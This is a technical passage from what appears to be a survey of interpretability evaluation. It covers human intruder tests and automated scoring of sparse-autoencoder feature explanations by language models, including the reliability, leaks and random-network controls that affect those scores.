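A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the intruder for topic $k$, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that person $s$ picked, and $S$ is the number of people (eight). In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the top words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis", but the topic model had put that word in the topic, so it was not the intruder. The topic would have scored very well on a measure of agreement, but it scored very poorly on the intrusion test.

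The topic model that usually predicted new documents best did worst when people tried to spot the intruder. This was early evidence that a good statistical fit does not guarantee readable parts, as SAE researchers also found. The researchers partly explained the result by the model's design. Because it learns which topics go together, the intruder may sometimes have come from a closely related topic and been harder to spot. The score therefore depends on the choice of intruder as well as on the topic.

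### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understood units in an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images that software had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

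People chose correctly 92 percent of the time with photographs and 82 percent with synthetic images, so the photographs were more informative, even though researchers had spent years working on synthetic images. With no reference images, people were close to chance, which shows that they were learning about the unit from the images and not just picking the more striking photograph.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and the average opinion was neutral, yet most of their choices were right. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right photograph. A rating study might therefore have missed knowledge that these participants had but could not put into words. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than anyone else. It also made little difference whether researchers had picked a unit for its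 clear visualization or drawn it at random, which is some reassurance about the hand-picked images in earlier papers, though the sample was small.

The 92 percent is an upper bound by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed checks for attention and reliability. Accuracy with photographs was about 80 percent for all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest.

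They then made the task harder for two of the models by taking the photographs to choose between from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. Although an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others do, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. It dropped further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy, so a high score on extreme images is weak evidence of how well people understand the unit's ordinary behavior.

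Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants with software that measures how similar the images are.

### Picking the right explanation out of four

The HIVE studies, in which people believed most of the wrong predictions they saw, also included a forced-choice task. Kim and colleagues showed participants an image with four possible classes and an explanation for each, such as four heatmaps. They again hid the class names and asked which class was correct. A tendency to believe explanations doesn't help people choose, because all four options have one. For two of the methods, Kim and colleagues also asked which class the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time on either question.

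| Images and method | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Everyday objects, GradCAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

In the earlier task, participants judged one GradCAM heatmap at a time and believed wrong predictions about birds nearly as often as correct ones. In the task in the first row, they compared four heatmaps and found the correct class 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their choice of the correct class was close to guessing, but they could identify the class the model had chosen more than half of the time. The heatmaps helped people identify the model's prediction but did little to help them judge whether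 it was correct, so they would be more useful to an interpretability researcher than to a birdwatcher.

### The intruder test for SAE features

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted word intrusion to SAE features to avoid relying on written explanations. Most evaluations test a written explanation of a feature, so a clear feature can score badly because its explanation is poor.

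Each question showed five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. The four came from the same tenth (decile) of the feature's activation range, so some questions used strong examples and others weak ones. Highlighting marked the tokens on which the feature was active or, in the intruder, a similar number of random tokens. A question about the ferry feature might include passages about a cancelled ferry, a postponed marathon, an abandoned match and a scrapped flight, with a passage about somebody painting a fence as the intruder.

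Guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time. Over 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, people found it 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time in the top deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Weak examples were harder, but people still did better than chance on them. Accuracy fell steeply in the image studies, but the reference images there always came from the extreme, while here all four examples came from the same level.

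People saw only about 10 to 20 questions per feature, so some features could have done well by luck. If a feature has no pattern at all and a person guesses on ten questions, the probability of getting at least five right is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{10-k} \approx 0.033$$

The table gives the same calculation for other pass marks, and the number of passes to expect if all 56 features were meaningless.

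| Pass mark out of 10 | Probability of passing by luck | Expected passes among 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 18 |
| 4 | 12% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.05 |

With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, about two features would pass by luck. A pass mark of 8 out of 20 would be about equally hard to reach by guessing. Luck can't explain the scores of the top third of the features, which got nine or more out of ten, because a person who guessed would do that about once in 240,000 attempts. Luck matters more when researchers search a large SAE for features that pass, since about 134 of 4,096 meaningless features would get at least five out of ten.

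The participants were the authors themselves. Wanting the features to be interpretable would not have helped them find an intruder, which is the main advantage of a task over a rating. But their experience would have helped, and people who had never seen an SAE might do worse. Some features also appeared in more than one question, and someone who recognized a feature would find its intruder more easily. Paulo and Belrose mixed the questions to reduce this effect, but they could not remove it.

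The highlighting may have revealed some answers. Many features are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes on neighboring ones. If four passages had whole phrases highlighted and the fifth had only scattered tokens highlighted, a participant could pick the fifth without knowing what the feature responds to. Highlighting plausible tokens in the intruder, such as those that activate some other feature, would prevent this.

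Two people took the test on 40 features, and their scores on each feature had a correlation of 0.87 (95 percent interval roughly 0.77 to 0.93), so they clearly found many of the same features easy. But each feature had only three to five questions. A person whose true accuracy on a feature was 65 percent would get one or none out of four right about an eighth of the time, and all four right nearly a fifth of the time. That much noise would normally keep the correlation well below 0.87. If the two people answered the same questions, some of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between individual questions rather than between features.

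### What a pass leaves open

If a feature passes the intruder test, people can recognize a pattern in the passages that activate it. This is stronger evidence than face validity because a participant can answer incorrectly. But it does not establish a label, since a participant could pick out the painted fence with any of the ferry feature's rival labels in mind. Choosing between those labels would require a near-miss intruder that fits one label but not another.

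Passing the test also doesn't show that a feature has the same meaning at all strengths. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If the feature meant the same thing whenever it was active, nobody should be able to tell the passages apart. When four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom, a language model picked the intruder 51 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features vary in degree, have more than one meaning, or both.

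The pattern may also come more from the text than from the model. Annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions as often as in its neurons, so people would probably do well on an intruder test with random directions too. Beating chance is therefore too easy a standard, and a better one would be to beat the score people reach on random directions, or on an SAE trained on a model with randomized weights.

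A failure is not conclusive either. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated settings might well fail even though its effect on the output is easy to describe, because the passages that activate it have little in common.

These tests do not change anything inside the model, so they cannot show that the model uses the feature. The Gated SAE paper says that its own evaluations do not test whether the features are causally meaningful steps in the model's computation.

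## How language models score explanations automatically

Forced-choice tests need people, who can only judge a limited number of features. Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons, and Paulo and Belrose tested 56, but a single SAE can have more than 65,000 features. Researchers therefore give most of the work to language models. One model writes an explanation of a feature, and another uses it to try to predict when the feature will be active.

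### The procedure

Details differ between papers, but most follow the same steps.

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Choose passages on which the feature is active, and mark the active tokens.
3. Give these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to a second language model, the scorer, along with new passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity on them.
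5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations and express the match as a number, the automated interpretability score.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical early version. The researchers took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and kept the 20 that activated the feature most. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of them, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the feature's activity on five others and on five random fragments. They used the weaker model because the method needed token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface supplied for GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

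### Simulation

In simulation, the oldest of these methods, the scorer guesses how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the guesses $s_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the scorer has the label "events cancelled or postponed" for the invented ferry feature and reads a new sentence in which each word counts as one token.

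| | The | airline | scrapped | tonight's | last | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scorer's guess | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both rows have a mean of 2. The top of the fraction is 48, and the two sums of squares are 66 and 48, so

$$r = \frac{48}{\sqrt{66 \times 48}} \approx 0.85$$

The score depends on how the guesses are distributed across tokens, so halving all of them would not change it. If the scorer had put its guess on the wrong token, with 6 for "flight" and 0 for everything else, it would have scored 0.13, even though it had correctly identified the sentence as being about a cancellation.

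### Detection and fuzzing

Detection is an easier task. The scorer reads whole passages and says whether each one activates the feature anywhere. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not. A scorer that said yes every time would be right on 50 of the 70, so the group reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of passage:

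$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

The table gives invented results for two labels of the ferry feature, and for a scorer that always says yes.

| Explanation | Active accepted (of 50) | Inactive rejected (of 20) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
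|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events cancelled or postponed | 35 | 19 | 77% | 82.5% |
| Something will not happen as hoped | 46 | 17 | 90% | 88.5% |
| None (always yes) | 50 | 0 | 71% | 50% |

The vaguer label scores higher because it covers the closed museum and the late trains, and few random passages describe a disappointment. If the 20 inactive passages had been about failed exams and lost matches, the scoring model might have rejected only five of them using the vague label, which would have given the label a balanced accuracy of 58.5 percent.

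Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. For the ferry feature, a mark on "scrapped" would be correct and a mark on "airline" would be incorrect. When EleutherAI first tried this, the scorer mostly failed to detect incorrect marks, although the researchers had placed them at random.

The three scores can differ for the same explanation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025), one feature's explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the scorer could recognize the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because it was too vague about which passages would activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation,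 where the scorer had to guess which part of each address was active.

### Purity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, define a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are exclusive to the concept in its explanation. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). The researchers discard the 1s, rank the other passages by the feature's activation, and calculate the average precision:

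$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At position $j$ in the ranking, $p_j$ is the share of passages so far that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found so far.

On the original ferry page, a scorer with the label "events cancelled or postponed" would probably give the top three passages a 2, the late trains a 1, and the museum and the declined invitation a 0. All the concept passages would rank above all the others, so purity would be 1, even though the feature is less active on museums. If the museum and the abandoned match had swapped places, purity would have been 0.92.

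Unlike the other scores, purity uses the scorer's ratings as ground truth, so the scorer's mistakes count against the feature. In simulation and detection, the scorer's answers are checked against the recorded activations.

Puri and colleagues found that many neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had explanations with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of explanations by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole. An explanation can correctly predict many of a neuron's activation peaks and still leave out other inputs that activate the neuron strongly.

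### From GPT-2 neurons to millions of features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain and simulate the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, they covered all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about a third of 1 percent, scored at least 0.8. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

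The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe two checks on the score. In the first, the OpenAI team replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, and the correlation between simulated and real activations tracked the result reasonably well, so the team mostly used the correlation. In the second, the team confirmed that people preferred the explanations that scored well. This check was needed because GPT-4 might have been decoding wording that meant little to a human reader.

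The team also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain, adjusting each one to raise its score. In one layer these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. This was an early hint that directions might be easier to explain than neurons, but a search for high scores will also find directions that happen to suit the scorer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from an early explainer and a model that was already old. By 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues, who developed this pipeline further, found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

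Paulo and colleagues also scored explanations of what a feature does to the output. They strengthened the feature while the model wrote and measured how much the resulting text helped the scorer guess the explanation. One feature made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to do better on this test. A meaningful feature can therefore get a low fuzzing score because the explainer looked at its inputs instead of its effect on the output.

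The 2023 method is still widely used. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes Neuronpedia, which is based on this method, as the leading platform for interpreting SAEs. The same paper trains models to write explanations and compares them with Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents such as the one built by Liu and colleagues run their own experiments before settling on an explanation.

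Researchers have also changed the test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a random test set for a rare feature may contain no active passages, so a scorer that always predicts no activation would be right every time. Their scorer instead ranks three passages with high, medium and low activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Average accuracy was 61.8 percent for the quarter of features that contribute most to an SAE's activity and 64.1 percent for the rest.

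In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating passages, describes the feature, and scores it using a rubric. The model does not have to predict anything about new text, so this method is closer to an automated version of Jermyn's ratings than to simulation or detection.

### The case for automation

Automation lets researchers score far more features than a panel of raters realistically could. Zhang and Wang, for example, scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Automation also makes it practical to test weak activations, which people tend to neglect, and random features instead of promising ones.

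Automated scores are also easier to repeat. Anyone with the same prompts, passages and open-weight scorer can rerun a detection test, whereas nobody can rerun Jermyn's ratings. The result may still depend heavily on the choice of prompts, passages and scorer, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found affected scores more than the SAE's design did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a simple rule could score well on existing test data without using the explanations.

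The people who set up a scoring pipeline have a stake in the paper's results and can tune the pipeline, even though the scorer itself has no stake and researchers can easily blind it to which SAE a feature came from. Puri and colleagues used their own framework to improve their explainer's prompts. The resulting explanations then scored higher on the framework's purity measure than those of another team, whose explainer had learned from explanations chosen for their simulation scores. Each team's explanations did well on the kind of score used to develop them. This is a reason to judge explanations by a score that played no part in producing them.

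### Prompts and examples

Every explainer prompt reflects someone's judgment of what makes a good explanation. Zhang and Wang limit explanations to 15 words and forbid terms such as "often" and "rarely". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, set the limit at 30 words and ask for explanations that are neither too specific nor too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* instructs the explainer to say when a pattern is unclear.

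Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer not to list possible interpretations and let it leave out uninformative examples. These instructions are a sensible way to get a short answer, but for the ferry feature they would hide that several labels fit, which a careful reader would most want to know.

People also choose which passages the explainer sees, and no choice works best for every feature. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature whose strongest examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation based on those examples scored 0.74 on detection. One based on the whole activation range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced a clear explanation that scored 0.89. The wider sample made the pattern harder for the explainer to identify, and the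 resulting explanation scored 0.54. The wider sample did better on average, but the scorer was also tested on the whole range, and a test restricted to strong examples would have favored the narrow explanations.

### People as the gold standard

Someone also has to decide whether a scorer is good enough. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation "the gold standard for interpretability" and accept language models as evaluators only if the models' judgments correlate strongly with people's.

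Comparing the scorer with people is useful even in a prediction task, where the recorded activations already supply the right answers. A low score may mean that the scorer misunderstood a good explanation, and a high score may mean that it found information in the wording that a person would miss. The comparison helps to rule out both problems. It does not show that the explanation is correct, because people and models can both mistake "coff" for coffee.

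Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 explanations fit a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead could be due to chance. People rated explanations whereas the scorer made predictions, and this difference in task may have lowered all three correlations. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, where people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, the rank correlation between the two was 0.85.

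Puri and colleagues compared scorers against GPT-4o rather than people, on the grounds that it did best on benchmarks. The smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with it on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0, but on only 45 percent of those it rated 1, meaning a partial match. GPT-4o rated about 85 percent of the passages 0, so a single overall agreement figure would have hidden most of the disagreement about partial matches.

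### How 97.3 percent and 0.74 can both be true

In the study by Jin and colleagues, three annotators read the same activating passages as the explainer for each of 30 features. They wrote their own explanation of each feature and predicted whether it would be active on 15 new passages, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini matched the annotators on 97.3 percent of predictions, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with theirs. Across annotators, the match ranged from 96.7 to 97.8 percent and the correlation from 0.63 to 0.86.

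A match of 97.3 percent leaves 12 disagreements in 450. Each feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were right, so one disagreement changes the score by about 0.07. That is a large change when most scores are close together near the top of the scale, as they probably were here, because the averages for the paper's five SAE designs ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

The invented counts below reproduce both figures. Each cell gives the number of features for which the model and the person got that many predictions right.

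| | Person: 15 right | Person: 14 right | Person: 13 right | Person: 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 15 right | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: 14 right | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model: 13 right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model: 12 right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model and the person make identical predictions for 18 features and differ on one passage for each of the other 12, so they match on 438 of 450 predictions, or 97.3 percent. The correlation between their scores is 0.74. The same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.98 if scores had varied more across features, with a standard deviation of three right answers instead of about 0.9.

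One test that Jin and colleagues print, for an explanation about round shapes, is mostly easy. Five of the 15 passages plainly describe something round or circular, and most of the others, such as a list of countries, do not. The only obvious difficulty is a passage about the "eleventh round" of a competition. Still, luck alone does not explain the 97.3 percent agreement. If about a third of all the passages activated their feature, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

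The match rate gives more reassurance about comparisons of whole SAEs, because disagreements that favor neither side tend to cancel out over many features. The correlation matters more for picking out the clearest few features, since one disputed passage can move a feature far up or down the list. Very small differences between SAEs remain doubtful. The method that Jin and colleagues propose averaged 0.924, and the SAE design it builds on averaged 0.921, a gap of about six predictions out of the 1,920 behind each average. They conclude only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability.

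## What automated scores measure

The 0.003 gap that Jin and colleagues found between two SAE designs means little if repeating the test would change either score by more than that. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests for comparing SAEs. One of them, the interpretability score, is a detection test. Chanin ran this test five times on a single SAE, with 1,000 randomly chosen features each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone concludes that one is better.

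The average score over 1,000 features can be stable even if the scores of individual features are not. It can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the explanations or with anything the model has learned.

### The same feature under different conditions

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports how the same feature's score changes with the test setup. The team, from ETH Zürich, used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied four things, one at a time. The text came from the Pile (the collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (a collection of web pages), Wikipedia, or computer code. The explainer was given one of five random samples of ten passages, drawn from the 100 that activated the feature most. The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. For the fourth change, the team tried three paraphrases of each explanation. Gemini Flash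 did all the scoring.

The table gives the ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
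| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when Gemini Flash reworded an explanation, so they seem to depend on the explanation's meaning. Fuzzing scores did change, which suggests that they depend partly on wording. Gemini Flash also did the scoring, however, and a different writer's paraphrases might have been harder for it to score.

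A feature's simulation score on one random draw did not predict its score on the next, although the draw should not matter at all. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the explanations were so similar, the researchers attribute the spread in simulation scores to the passages used for scoring.

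Across the five draws, the average simulation score for Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, with each average covering about 240 features. If luck had affected each feature separately, it would have largely canceled out and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths, so something else must have moved the scores of most features together within each draw. The prompt printed in the paper also has the scorer give one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as a test of every token. The near-zero figures are therefore a reason to repeat simulation tests, but they are weaker evidence about how other versions of simulation behave.

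Detection scores did not rank features reliably, although their averages hardly changed between draws (0.61 to 0.63 for Pythia). Each score rests on about 20 passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. That is roughly the standard deviation across features, so a few changed answers are enough to reorder them. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. The same was true of simulation and purity. A researcher who scores thousands of features and studies the ten best may therefore be studying features that scored high by chance.

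Score differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature for legal phrases may really be clearer in an encyclopedia than in computer code. But the Pile and C4 are both general web text, so such real differences can't easily explain why the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

### Why SAE design explained so little

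The ETH team also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. They treated a score as a sum:

$$s_{ijklm} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \delta_l + \epsilon_m$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, and the other terms are the effects of the feature, the text collection, the draw, the explainer and the SAE design (its architecture). Each effect has a variance, and a source's share is its variance divided by the total:

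$$\rho_f = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}$$

The published shares also include one for wording. They add up to about 100 percent without counting differences between features, so they show only how the rest of the variation is divided.

For Pythia, SAE design accounted for 2 percent or less of the variation in each of the four scores. The draw accounted for 50 percent of the variation in simulation scores, and the text collection accounted for 38 percent. For Apertus, SAE design accounted for 15 percent of the variation in detection scores, compared with 46 percent for the text collection. Design accounted for 3 percent or less of the variation in the other scores.

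The designs may produce features that are about equally readable. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations under simulation scoring, and it almost disappeared under fuzzing. But the analysis could also have missed real differences. Features in one SAE can't be matched to features in another, so the researchers could compare only whole distributions of scores. Two SAEs with equally clear features for quite different concepts would look the same in that comparison.

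The shares also depend on how different the options are. Replacing web pages with computer code is a drastic change, while the three SAE designs were all trained on the same model's activations. Including a deliberately bad SAE would have raised the share for design.

These results cast the most doubt on comparisons between papers that used different passages or explainers. Comparing two SAEs with an identical procedure is more reliable, though it may still miss small differences. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns features at several levels of detail, and trained each version three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and the interpretability score was not one of them. When Chanin compared SAEs that were deliberately very different, the measures ranked them in broadly the same order.

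### Scoring well without the explanation

Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that affects every run. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for such errors by measuring how well a simple program could do on a test without seeing the explanation.

Chen started with fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not. In an active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks tokens at random. It marks as many as the average number of tokens with any activation in the active passages, rounded up.

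Suppose the ferry feature has an activation of 9 on "scrapped", 2 on "tonight's" and 1 on "flight". Only "scrapped" reaches 30 percent of the maximum, so the passage gets one mark. But three tokens are active, so if the other active passages are similar, every inactive passage gets three marks.

In the stored tests, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A program that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, and labeled any passage with a different number as active, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models scored 0.838 on the same tests.

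The language models are not given the number of marks in the inactive passages, so the comparison favors the program. Chen also tried a program that uses all the marks in a test and answers yes for any passage with fewer marks than the maximum. On 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, its lead was too uncertain to show that it performed better.

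There is a limit to how well any program can do from the marks alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the marks in active and inactive passages differ. It is 1 if no pattern of marks appears in both kinds of passage and 0 if every pattern is equally common in both. Researchers can therefore remove the leak by giving inactive passages the same patterns as active ones, which reduces any such program to guessing.

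Chen found similar leaks elsewhere. The last row of the table gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy.

| Test material | What gives the answer away | Simple program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Inactive passages have more marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | Inactive passages have more marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current fuzzing software | Inactive passages always have a mark at one fixed position | 0.978 | Not reported |
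| OpenAI's 2023 simulation data | The file lists the five strongest passages first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's file, so it could not have used that clue. The result matters because of what it implies about the correlation. A simulator can earn a good correlation by knowing which passages activate a neuron, by knowing which tokens do so within a passage, or both:

$$r = c_{\text{tokens}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-G)} + c_{\text{passages}}\sqrt{BG}$$

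Here $c_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation within passages, and $c_{\text{passages}}$ is the correlation between the real and guessed passage averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $G$ is the same share for the guesses. Guessing a passage's true average for every token in it would score exactly $\sqrt{B}$. For the 400 neurons that Chen examined, this score averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160, even though such guesses don't distinguish between tokens in the same passage.

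### Whether language models use the leaks

A leak affects a score only if the scorer uses it. Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 fuzzing tests with matching marks and reran them with Llama-3.1-70B. The mark-counting program's score fell to 0.499, but Llama's changed by only 0.001, so Llama had not been relying on the marks. It is less clear whether Gemini 2.0 Flash relied on them. Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, but those passages may also have been harder to judge.

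Shuffling the explanations among features is a more direct test of whether a scorer uses them. Chen cut new 64-token passages for 49 features, placing the strongest token at random so that the scorer couldn't infer it from its position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when they were shuffled. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The correlations with the right explanations are modest, but they depend almost entirely on those explanations.

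Chen did not find that the leaks had put features in the wrong order. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new passages and 0.51 with the scores of a program that always guesses the middle token. In one published comparison, an SAE with about 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. The mark-counting program gave the smaller SAE a higher score, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap.

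The published rankings may be right, but this evidence does little to confirm them, because the test for damage to rankings was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a position clue in the data for half of 43 features, the test failed to detect a problem in any of 200 attempts.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

An explanation can be accurate, and a scorer can read it properly, even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. One version was the ordinary trained model, while others had either random weights of similar magnitude or the weights from before training. In a control version, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of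 each token, so a repeated word gave it a different input each time.

Llama-3.1-70B generated explanations for 100 features from each SAE and was tested on them with fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits the readable difference Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023 when they scrambled a one-layer model.

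The control helps explain the result. A random network still treats "span" differently from "file", because each word enters it as a fixed list of numbers. An SAE can pick up that difference, and "the word 'span'" is then a correct explanation of the feature. Once the researchers replaced the words with noise, there was nothing left to explain. The control also makes it unlikely that Llama was exploiting leaks in the test, since leaks would probably have raised the control's score too.

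Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity spreads across different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activity, in its top-activating examples, that falls on token $v$. A feature that responds only to the token "span" has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The trained and random models therefore had different kinds of features, but the fuzzing score did not distinguish them because both kinds were easy to predict.

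### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers made one SAE with a random, fixed encoder and another with a random, fixed decoder. In a third, the decoder was trained, but each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

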